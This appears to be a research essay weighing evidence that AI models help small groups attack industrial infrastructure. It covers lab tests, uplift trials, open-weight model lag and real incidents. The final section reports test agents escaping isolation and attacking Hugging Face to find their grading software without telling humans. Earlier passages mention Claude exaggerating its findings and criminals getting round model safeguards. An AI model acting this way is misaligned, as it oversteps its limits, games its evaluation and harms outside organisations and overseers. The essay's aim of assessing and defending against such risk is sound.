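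InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the laboratory's firewalls, network separation and protective software on individual machines delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially did not accept a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way. They were also harder to detect when they used the devices' own protocols and already trusted network connections. Neither InfoCom nor Help Net Security mentions any staff trying to remove the models.

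The models did have to wait for human approval before any physical action and, according to InfoCom, before each exploit. A laboratory with moving machinery needs such a rule, but it makes the test less like an attack by beginners, who might approve everything, including a mistake that would break the equipment and that an approver who knows it could stop. To judge how much this mattered, a reader would need to know how often the approvers refused and whether the time they took counted towards the 16 minutes.

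Moving a robotic arm is a physical effect, but much easier than keeping a factory shut for a week. Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary and says the consequences at a working site would depend on the site's design, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

### Plans built from supplied information

Frenos, a company that simulates attacks on OT networks, tested the narrower ability to plan an attack. It gave ten models information about a target, their existing access, the available actions and the goal. The models had to arrange the actions into a plan, and Frenos used a simulator to check whether the plan would reach the goal. No model had to find the target, break into it or send a command to a real device.

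Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the study's 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulator runs. Frenos did not name the models, but Key4biz gives their success rates at planning:

| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 percent |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 percent |
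| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2 percent |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

Some press accounts confused these figures. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) applies the term "frontier" only to the three weaker frontier models, which makes it seem that the most advanced systems did worse than some other group. Yeni Şafak's headline makes the 90 percent sound like a result for AI models in general. If Frenos gave every model the same number of attempts, the average across all ten was between 38 and 43 percent. This is a range because the press accounts don't give scores for the two remaining open-weight models.

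The gap between 90 and 32 percent is hard to explain without the models' names. The lower-scoring frontier models may be older or smaller, or they may have refused some of the requests. Safeguards that made a model refuse requests would lower its score, yet the highest scores all came from commercial models. This is evidence against Yeni Şafak's suggestion that the gap between commercial and open-weight models reveals differences in their safeguards.

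Frenos also reported *coverage*, the share of attack routes for which a model produced a valid plan at least once, and *consistency*, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Coverage would matter most to an attacker with a good simulator, who could generate many plans and keep one that worked. Consistency matters more without a simulator, because the attacker might learn that a plan was wrong only when it failed at the plant. Some of the faulty plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the model didn't have, which are errors a specialist could catch but a beginner might miss.

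Harry Thomas, Frenos's technology chief, told reporters that the company had used a relatively simple setup and that better tools could have given the models more of an advantage. That is plausible, though Frenos didn't test it.

A comparison with ordinary software would also have been useful. Once someone has listed the possible actions and their requirements, finding a sequence that reaches the goal is partly a search problem, which a conventional program can solve. The models' success is more impressive if the list was incomplete or they had to interpret messy information about the plant. Gathering that information is often the hard part for a real attacker.

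### Research on unfamiliar equipment

The largest claimed speedup comes from Claroty, an Israeli company that secures industrial systems. According to ynet, its researchers used AI and limited computing resources to reproduce about six months of research on industrial refrigeration systems in 28 minutes. Attackers had disrupted such systems in France in October. If the six months represented one person's full-time work, the AI-assisted work was more than 2,000 times as fast.

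This ratio compares two different tasks. The original researchers had to choose where to look and abandon ideas that failed, and they may have spent part of the six months obtaining equipment. People repeating the work already know what there is to find, an advantage Aisle also had when it reproduced Anthropic's findings.

If Claroty tested the model on products whose flaws it had already published, the model may have found the results on the internet or in its training data. Claroty has published flaws in two refrigeration controllers, the Danfoss AK-SM 800A and the Copeland XWEB Pro, and Climate Control News reports that both manufacturers have issued fixes. ThreatCluster's *Tipranks Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Copeland XWEB Pro Refrigeration Controllers* lists 23 flaws in the Copeland product, including predictable administrator credentials. ynet doesn't name the products or the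 model, or explain what counted as reproducing the research.

Forescout's test was slower and much better documented. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one WAGO PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar WAGO controller without access to the source code. They started with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had to switch to Opus 4.6. Claude eventually succeeded, but only after a researcher steered it away from dead ends, pointed it to the relevant code and helped it interpret parts of the program.

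The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two demonstrations of what the exploit could do. But when the researchers tried to extend the attack, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the device's memory and permanently destroyed the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the device.

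The Firefox experiment showed that Opus 4.6 was much weaker at writing exploits than Mythos Preview. A stronger model would probably need less help with a PLC, but a wrong guess on such equipment can still end the attempt.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, has also used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, as described in Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. PNNL's *Faster adversary emulation helps defenders stop cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Claude cut the time needed from weeks to minutes. The researchers were reconstructing attacks for defenders to study, which is easier than devising a new attack on an unfamiliar plant because other people have already worked out the attack.

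### What outsiders can check

| Test | What the model received | What it had to do | Defences | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, "Cooling Tower" | Access to the network | Carry out a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial system | No active defenders and no penalty for alarms | Completing all seven steps |
| Booz Allen | Network boundaries and general directions | Meet eight objectives in a laboratory plant | Firewalls, network separation, protective software and device settings | Meeting the objective, with human approval of physical actions |
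| Frenos | Target, initial access, possible actions and goal | Arrange the actions into a plan | Not reported | A plan that reaches the goal in a simulator |
| Claroty | Not reported | Repeat earlier research on refrigeration systems | Not reported | Not reported |

Three of these four tests come from companies that sell security services. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the Chantilly laboratory alongside the company's services. In September, Booz Allen released its earlier report on AI attackers together with a product that misleads them, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen: Frontier AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. CyberSecTools describes Frenos's product as simulating attacks on a digital copy of a customer's OT network, which closely resembles the exercise Frenos set the models.

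These companies benefit when customers worry about AI attacks, so outsiders need enough detail to check their results. This commercial interest doesn't always lead to alarming findings. Forescout, which also sells security products, reported that its own experiment destroyed a controller, and Booz Allen reported the nine scores of zero.

AISI identified the Mythos Preview checkpoint and published the number of runs, so readers can calculate how uncertain the result is. Booz Allen described its equipment, the defences and several failed attempts, and a well-equipped laboratory could build something similar. But it declined to name the two models, so outsiders can't repeat the test with the same ones or tell whether attackers can already use them. Frenos's results have the same problem, although the separate scores show how much the models differed. Outsiders can check the flaws Claroty published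 against the manufacturers' fixes, but the account of the 28-minute test is not detailed enough for them to repeat it.

Forescout disclosed the most about its method, including the models, some of its prompts, the cost and the researcher's interventions. But one success on one device isn't enough to establish a success rate.

### The links these tests support

Completing an intrusion has the strongest support of the seven links in the claim. Mythos Preview completed the "Cooling Tower" test, and Booz Allen's models crossed from one zone to another despite firewalls and other protections. Neither test had defenders trying to remove the intruder, so the results support this link only for sites where nobody notices or responds in time.

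The tests partly support the claim that AI can affect a physical process. Booz Allen's models moved real equipment and got around some obstacles, but the press accounts describe no test against a dedicated safety controller or against staff restoring operations by hand. Frenos's results add little evidence on this point because its simulator checked plans against information the company had supplied.

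The evidence that AI can find and exploit flaws in operational technology is weaker. Booz Allen's models wrote working exploits, and Claude adapted one for Forescout with a lot of help, but Claroty's account isn't detailed enough to show that a model discovered anything. Where controllers accept commands from anyone, attackers can skip both steps.

None of the tests shows that one operation could disrupt many sites. The 14 devices behind Booz Allen's gateway all belonged to the same laboratory plant. Forescout's experience is mild evidence that one operation could not, because moving an exploit between two similar controllers from the same manufacturer took several days of expert work, though Forescout used an older AI model.

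The last two links, that few people are needed and that they would fail without AI, remain untested. Booz Allen compared AI with several specialists working for days, and Claroty compared it with six months of research, but both comparisons rely on estimates or past work. No published account of these tests describes a team that attempted the same task without a model, and specialists set up every test.

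## Tests of whether fewer or less skilled people suffice

The last two links are that few people are needed and that they would fail without AI. Researchers can test both directly by giving some people the model, withholding it from others and comparing the results, but very few have done so for cyberattacks.

### Why a model's own score does not measure uplift

When a model completes "The Last Ones" by itself, testers don't learn what people could achieve with or without the model, so they can't calculate uplift. Some researchers still use solo scores as a substitute. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk assessment from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe uplift as AI multiplying human attackers' abilities, but they estimate it by having AI agents solve capture-the-flag exercises alone.

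Testing a model alone can understate or overstate what people would achieve with it. An experienced hacker may notice that the model is stuck and redirect it, and so do better than the model alone. A beginner may get less out of a model than it would achieve unaided. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of biology problems, models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. Those novices were still about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (the 95 percent interval runs from 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert results existed.

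### A trial that would measure it

Researchers would first test each volunteer's skill, then randomly assign people at each skill level to work with or without the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more capable. Both groups need the same time, computers, conventional tools and internet access. They also need the same reward for succeeding, or the people with AI may try harder. Running the model alone on the same tasks would show whether the people contribute anything.

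The task should resemble a real operation. For infrastructure, that means attacking a defended replica plant like the one described earlier, starting from outside an unfamiliar network.

A group can be small without being unskilled, so testing the "few people" link requires a different comparison, for example between teams of three with the model and equally skilled teams of ten without it. The claim would be supported if the small teams did about as well as the large ones, so the researchers must decide beforehand how much worse the small teams can do and still count as equal. Suppose both kinds of team have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the researchers want to rule out a shortfall of more than 20 percentage points. They would need about 78 teams of each kind, or just over 1,000 people, by the usual formula (5 percent error, 80 percent power). Nobody appears to have published such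 a trial for cyberattacks.

### The RAND trial

The most relevant evidence on skill comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. The trial tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were three chains of challenges covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

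On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was too small for this result to show that AI made no difference. If 30 percent of novices finished without AI and 48 percent with it, researchers would need about 110 novices in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The trial had 157 people across all skill levels. An 18-point rise could be due to chance, but a real rise of that size would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

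Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. Because the figures cover only people who finished, they could understate the real gain. If AI helped slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage. If so, models of that generation would have increased the number of people who start an attack more than the number who complete a difficult one.

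Safeguards led the AI to refuse requests from half of the participants who had access to it, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial may therefore understate how much an unrestricted model would help.

### The same challenges, a few months later

By April 2026, the result for the harder chains was out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The participants had used AI as a chatbot and had eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

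This test also measured AI working alone, but the earlier trial supplies much of the missing comparison. Almost nobody without AI finished the harder chains, so if novices can start Claude Code and let it work, their success rate would rise from near zero to nearly 100 percent. The researchers think anyone who can install the program could do this. They are probably right for these exercises, since the agent needs only one plain instruction and a beginner would have few chances to interfere. But no novice took part in the test, and in at least one case a model built on progress that a different model had left on the target. If that run counts as a success, the model had an easier task than the participants in the earlier trial.

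Sperisen and colleagues also say it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Their test supports this only for vulnerable machines that nobody is monitoring, and they say future tests need active defenders.

Uplift trials in biology go out of date just as quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reexamined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The advice had become more accurate by 2026. When a trial takes months to run and publish, its results may describe models that people no longer use. Researchers should therefore keep the tasks and the results of the group without AI, as RAND did, and repeat the test on new models.

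### Contests and smaller studies

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, comes closest to a comparison between teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 that used no AI. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5 percent, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

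The teams were not randomly assigned. People who had prepared an AI agent for the contest may have been more committed than hobbyists who signed up and lost interest. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, which inflates the overall ratio. Comparing only the top teams avoids some of this problem, but 5 percent of 120 is only six teams.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest, that experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled ones did worse. The organisers seem to have judged skill by a team's final rank, which AI itself affects. If so, the contest can't settle which conclusion is right. A trial would need to measure skill before giving teams the model.

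Practitioners quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) say that Mythos-like models work best with a skilled person in control. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, adds that experienced attackers already have that skill. If so, a few former intelligence officers might gain more from the strongest models than a few beginners would, even though beginners gained more on RAND's easiest chain.

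Other studies cover parts of the question:

- Tariq (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found that AI helped people in a controlled study of 58 participants, but the tasks were defensive: recognising deceptive emails and detecting intrusions.
- *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 messages that contestants exchanged with an AI assistant, and compares people with agents working alone.
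- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one student with no hacking experience, which is too few to separate the effect of the AI from the student's own ability.
- Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, tested whether mid-2025 models would help with eight simple attacks of the kind an unskilled person might try. They tested the models' willingness and ability to help, and did not run a trial on novices.

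### Engineers without security training

Anthropic's best-known evidence about unskilled users is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with "no formal security training" asked Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If the account is accurate, the model supplied security expertise the engineers had not formally studied.

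Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this, how many times, or how often they failed. The number of attempts could change what the story means. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, the model took full control of a program about once in 700 attempts. At that rate, 500 runs started in the evening would have about an even chance of producing at least one success by morning (1 − (699/700)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51). At the price of the OpenBSD search, those runs would cost up to $10,000. An engineer who succeeded on a single attempt would have had far better luck or a much easier target.

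The help available matters too. Engineers at an AI company can usually program well, and these worked alongside the people who had built Anthropic's scaffold for finding flaws, with a model the public couldn't use. A shop assistant with the same model might not know which program to choose or how to tell a working exploit from a convincing report of one.

The engineers' work ended once they had the exploit. As far as the account shows, they did not have to find an organisation running the vulnerable program, use the exploit against its defences, stay hidden or do anything with the access. Anthropic also did not give the same task to similar engineers without the model. Without it, such engineers would very probably have failed to write the exploit overnight, so the anecdote is decent evidence of uplift at that one step.

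### What limits on access do

A small group also needs a model that will help it. The developer of a closed model can choose its customers, train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Restricting release to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps out most small groups as long as no comparable model is available elsewhere. It does little to stop a group that has an insider at one of those organisations or steals access.

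Refusals slow people down and may deter those with little patience or skill, as in the RAND trial. According to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*, researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde looked for the effect on actual criminals in 97,895 threads from underground forums. The Croatian news site tportal reports in *Kibernetički kriminalci zasad imaju više problema nego koristi pri korištenju AI alata* that forum users had little success getting around mainstream models' safeguards. Many turned to older open models, which were weaker and often needed much more computing power.

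The study appeared in March 2026, before the strongest open models of that year, and criminals with a working method have good reason not to discuss it on a forum. Refusals don't stop everyone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that one unskilled hacker breached 14 companies with help from two commercial AI agents.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. How long restricted release protects against small groups therefore depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

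### How far open-weight models are behind

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It used five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and ten runs on "The Last Ones".

| Open-weight model | Short cyber tasks | "The Last Ones" | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
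|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the range doesn't fit that estimate, because the model did worse than one released seven months earlier, which was not among the best even then. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), separately judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The eight-month lag reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according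 to CAISI evaluation* refers to overall ability, so it doesn't contradict AISI's figure for cyber tasks.

Money is not much of a barrier to long runs. The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and the five-person team in the earlier example could pay for more than 2,000 runs with GLM-5.2 on its $100,000 budget. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, however, and a developer that hosts its model can see what customers do with it. To escape all monitoring, a group would need to run the model on computers it controls, which may cost more.

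### Kimi K3 and a prediction to check

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026 and completed "The Last Ones" that month. Adding the lag of four to seven months to the announcement date gives a simple forecast that an open-weight model should match it between 7 August and 7 November.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the range "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, an open-weight model that could finish the range was available about a week and a half before the window opened.

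The completion rates don't show whether Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed one attempt in ten and Mythos Preview three in ten, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 58 percent of comparisons. On average, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22. The difference is clearer on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview reached the top rung on 21 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

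| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited to the top rung of ExploitBench (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

GLM-5.2's zero comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the joint assessment. The forecast came true early for a single completion, but Kimi K3 was still far behind on exploits. UK AISI's blog listed no cyber test of a newer open-weight model by 25 November, so its published results can't show whether one caught up before the window closed. AISI had also warned that the lag measured on earlier models might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

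An attacker may not need a full match, since even a true success rate of 10 percent would give about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The chance against a real company would be lower, partly because the range was deliberately built with a path to the goal.

The table also overstates what a small group gives up by choosing Kimi K3. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which public users normally face, but left Kimi K3's on. Four publicly released closed models have also completed the range. A group that wants this level of ability can therefore try a stronger model that may refuse to help or may report the group, or a weaker one that will probably cooperate.

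Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders more time to prepare for its ability to write exploits than for the abilities it showed on the range. By early November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so defenders had used only part of that time.

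## What real attacks show

Real incidents are the only direct evidence of what people have done with AI models to organisations that never agreed to a test. Researchers running a test choose the target and can read everything the model does, but investigators have to reconstruct a real attack from whatever evidence survives, because attackers choose their own targets and hide their methods.

### How to read an incident

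Any claim about what AI contributed to an attack depends first on evidence that the attackers used it. The AI developer's logs are usually the best evidence, because they record what users asked for and what the model did. But only the developer can read them, they cover only its own models, and they may contain little about what happened inside the victim's network.

Investigators sometimes recover files that the attackers left on a server, such as scripts or conversations with a model, and other specialists can examine the same files. A conversation shows fairly clearly what the attackers needed help with. A script by itself is weaker evidence, because its style rarely proves whether a person or a model wrote it. Speed is even weaker evidence, because ordinary scanning software could search the whole internet for a particular device long before 2025, so an attack that reaches hundreds of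 sites in one night does not necessarily involve AI.

An attack may be called "AI-assisted" whether the model corrected the spelling in a deceptive email or ran most of the break-in. "Attack on infrastructure" is just as vague, since it can mean copying a utility's emails or stopping its pumps. A useful account therefore includes what the model did and whether the intruders reached operational technology (OT).

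Attacks by state hackers are also poor evidence of what small groups can do, and first impressions of who was responsible can be wrong. *Beyond Hacktivism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a group called CyberAv3ngers broke into US water systems in 2023 and presented itself as a band of protesters. In 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps for directing the operation.

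It is hardest to establish whether the attack would have succeeded without AI, because nobody can rerun it that way. The best substitute is to examine what the same or similar attackers achieved before they had the model, and whether the model supplied something they lacked.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study of misuse, reports that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries.

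The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available hacking tools. Claude then scanned systems, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login credentials and moved through a victim's cloud systems without waiting for instructions at each step. People set the aims and directed the final download of stolen data.

Anthropic's logs are good evidence of what Claude did. But security researchers objected that the company had named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have searched for. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm the break-ins or the link to China. They also couldn't check the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which depends on how one counts the work. Anthropic conceded that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Guru and colleagues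 describe the techniques in more detail but don't name victims either.

Even if every detail is right, the campaign is weak evidence for the small-group claim. A state-sponsored group could probably have hired people to do the same work with the same tools, so the case shows that AI saved labour but doesn't show that it supplied missing skill. The attackers stole data, and neither of Anthropic's accounts describes an attempt to control physical equipment.

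### The Monterrey water utility

Outsiders have seen much more of the evidence from an intrusion at the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole a large amount of data. Gambit Security recovered files from the attacker and asked Dragos to help analyse those related to the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, mostly AI-written malicious scripts.

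Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and improved the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours.

The attacker got into the office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Within hours, Claude had identified a server that linked the office network to the utility's industrial systems and classified it as a valuable target. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further towards the industrial systems.

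The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems or real knowledge of them, so Claude apparently supplied the missing expertise. This is the best evidence so far from a real attack that AI can help an attacker towards operational technology (OT). The evidence is limited because a specialist would also have recognised the server, and because the attempt to get past it failed. Nobody knows whether the attacker was one person or a large team.

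Dragos concludes that current models offer no new abilities specific to operational technology (OT), but make OT easier to notice for intruders who are already in the office network. Dragos sells OT monitoring and recommends it in the same article, so it has an interest in saying that AI makes OT easier to notice. Its conclusion that models offer no new OT abilities is more convincing, because it plays down a threat that helps Dragos sell its products. Dragos also writes that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

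### The disruptive attacks of 2026

Attackers did disrupt physical services later in 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began in February.

| Attack | Effect | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| US water systems, July | More than 100 systems targeted; some boil-water notices and manual operation | Not officially named; outside experts suspect Iran |
| UK gas-turbine power plant, July | Offline for four days | Suspected Iranian hackers |
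| Refrigeration in France, October | About 700 businesses affected, food destroyed, at least 15 fires | An IRGC unit, according to the French government |
| Refrigeration across Europe, November | More than 100 businesses affected in at least 11 countries | Not officially named; Russia-aligned groups claimed responsibility |

Hackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote that attacks had "hit" more than 100 facilities, but many of the targeted systems may have kept working. At least 30 of the incidents took place in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). By 19 August, federal officials had not formally linked Iran to the water attacks,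 and President Trump had said he did not believe Iran was involved.

The evidence on the French attack is much firmer. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) describes a report in which France's cyber crisis centre, which includes the country's intelligence services, blames an IRGC unit called Shahid Kaveh. US agencies have identified this unit as CyberAv3ngers. The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) lists the evidence as digital infrastructure, similarities to other intrusions and traces of Farsi. Iran denies involvement. Prosecutors have requested arrest warrants for three men, but the accounts of the report don't say how many people carried out the attack.

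None of the AI tests on industrial equipment showed that one operation could disrupt many separately run sites. The French attack disrupted supermarkets, butchers' shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories in a single night. The sites were poorly protected. ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* reports that the hackers used a known flaw in refrigeration systems connected to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* found that the manuals for one affected brand had told installers to make the controllers reachable from outside. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* reports that the attackers found the systems with a scanning tool made in China, and does not mention any use of AI.

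The November attacks also reached the French blood service. The attacker could change the temperature, but the service's own alarms went off and staff moved the blood in time to save it. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reported on 25 November that nobody had yet attributed the attacks outside France.

### What is known about AI's part in these attacks

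Help Net Security wrote in October that nobody had publicly attributed the attacks on US water utilities or the UK power plant to AI. The Center for AI Safety had earlier written that Iranian hackers were suspected of using AI against infrastructure in both countries, and cited a US government warning of 19 August. Reading the warning helps reconcile the two statements.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), reports that hackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, for "reconnaissance and capability development" against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts exploit known flaws and use a public software library, and the hackers also take advantage of weak or default passwords. The agencies think the hackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure.

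The agencies don't name the hackers or connect the scripts to the July outages. Their technical account doesn't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have intelligence they can't publish, so their statement deserves more weight than a commentator's guess, but outsiders can't check it. The agencies' statement is evidence that someone was using AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, but not that AI caused an outage, so Help Net Security's statement still stands.

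The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. That is plausible, particularly for a beginner, but they cite no comparison with people working without AI. The public library would already have made the task much easier for an experienced programmer.

In December, the security company Recorded Future published signs that CyberAv3ngers was building AI into its operations. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, an Axios article (Sabin, 2026), describes two of these signs. The group appeared to have set up LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives users access to many AI models through one interface. Recorded Future also saw traffic between servers probably linked to the group and servers hosting Claude.

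Traffic shows that two computers communicated, but not what anyone asked the model to do. A hacker might have used Claude to find a flaw in a controller or to translate an email. Anthropic may be able to learn more by checking whether anyone using the accounts behind this traffic asked about refrigeration before October.

Recorded Future's researchers believe that the group or an affiliate was probably behind two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But Sabin also reports that the company has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or established whether AI played a part in them. An Israeli incident responder told the US broadcaster NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly. This may be right, and Claroty's refrigeration research, which cost about $6 in AI usage, suggests that such help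 was cheap. But neither the responder's account nor Claroty's research shows that the attackers in France needed AI's help.

The group's earlier attacks are the closest we have to a comparison without AI. In 2023 and 2024, it broke into industrial controllers in several US states but caused very little disruption. If the French government is right, the same unit was destroying food at hundreds of businesses by October 2026. Better AI is one possible reason for the change. But the earlier period wasn't entirely free of AI. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that hackers linked to the group had used to research industrial equipment.

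War may also explain the increase in industrial hacking. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics explains more of it than AI does. Tufts, whose company sells protection for industrial equipment, could have blamed AI just as easily. Recorded Future (2026) had similarly judged in July that AI had "very likely accelerated existing Iranian capabilities" rather than created new ones. Alexander Leslie, an adviser at the company, told Cybersecurity Dive that Iran-linked groups had used AI to map industrial control systems and research ways to exploit them. AI may therefore have made these attacks faster or more frequent, but no published evidence shows that they would have failed without it.

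### Models that attacked real organisations during tests

In several other incidents in 2026, the attackers were AI models under test. Nobody had to infer AI's role, because the developers and testers had complete records of what the models did. The models had been given other tasks, and nobody had told them to attack these organisations.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages. According to the Center for AI Safety, they attacked the company to look for information about the software that graded their work. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined in, divided the attack into eight lines of work, and did not alert a human.

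The target, Hugging Face, was a real company with staff who could respond. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack began on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The company's defences therefore revealed the intrusion within days but did not prevent it. Hugging Face was a harder target than an undefended cyber range, but the attack doesn't show how the agents would fare against a closely monitored grid control centre.

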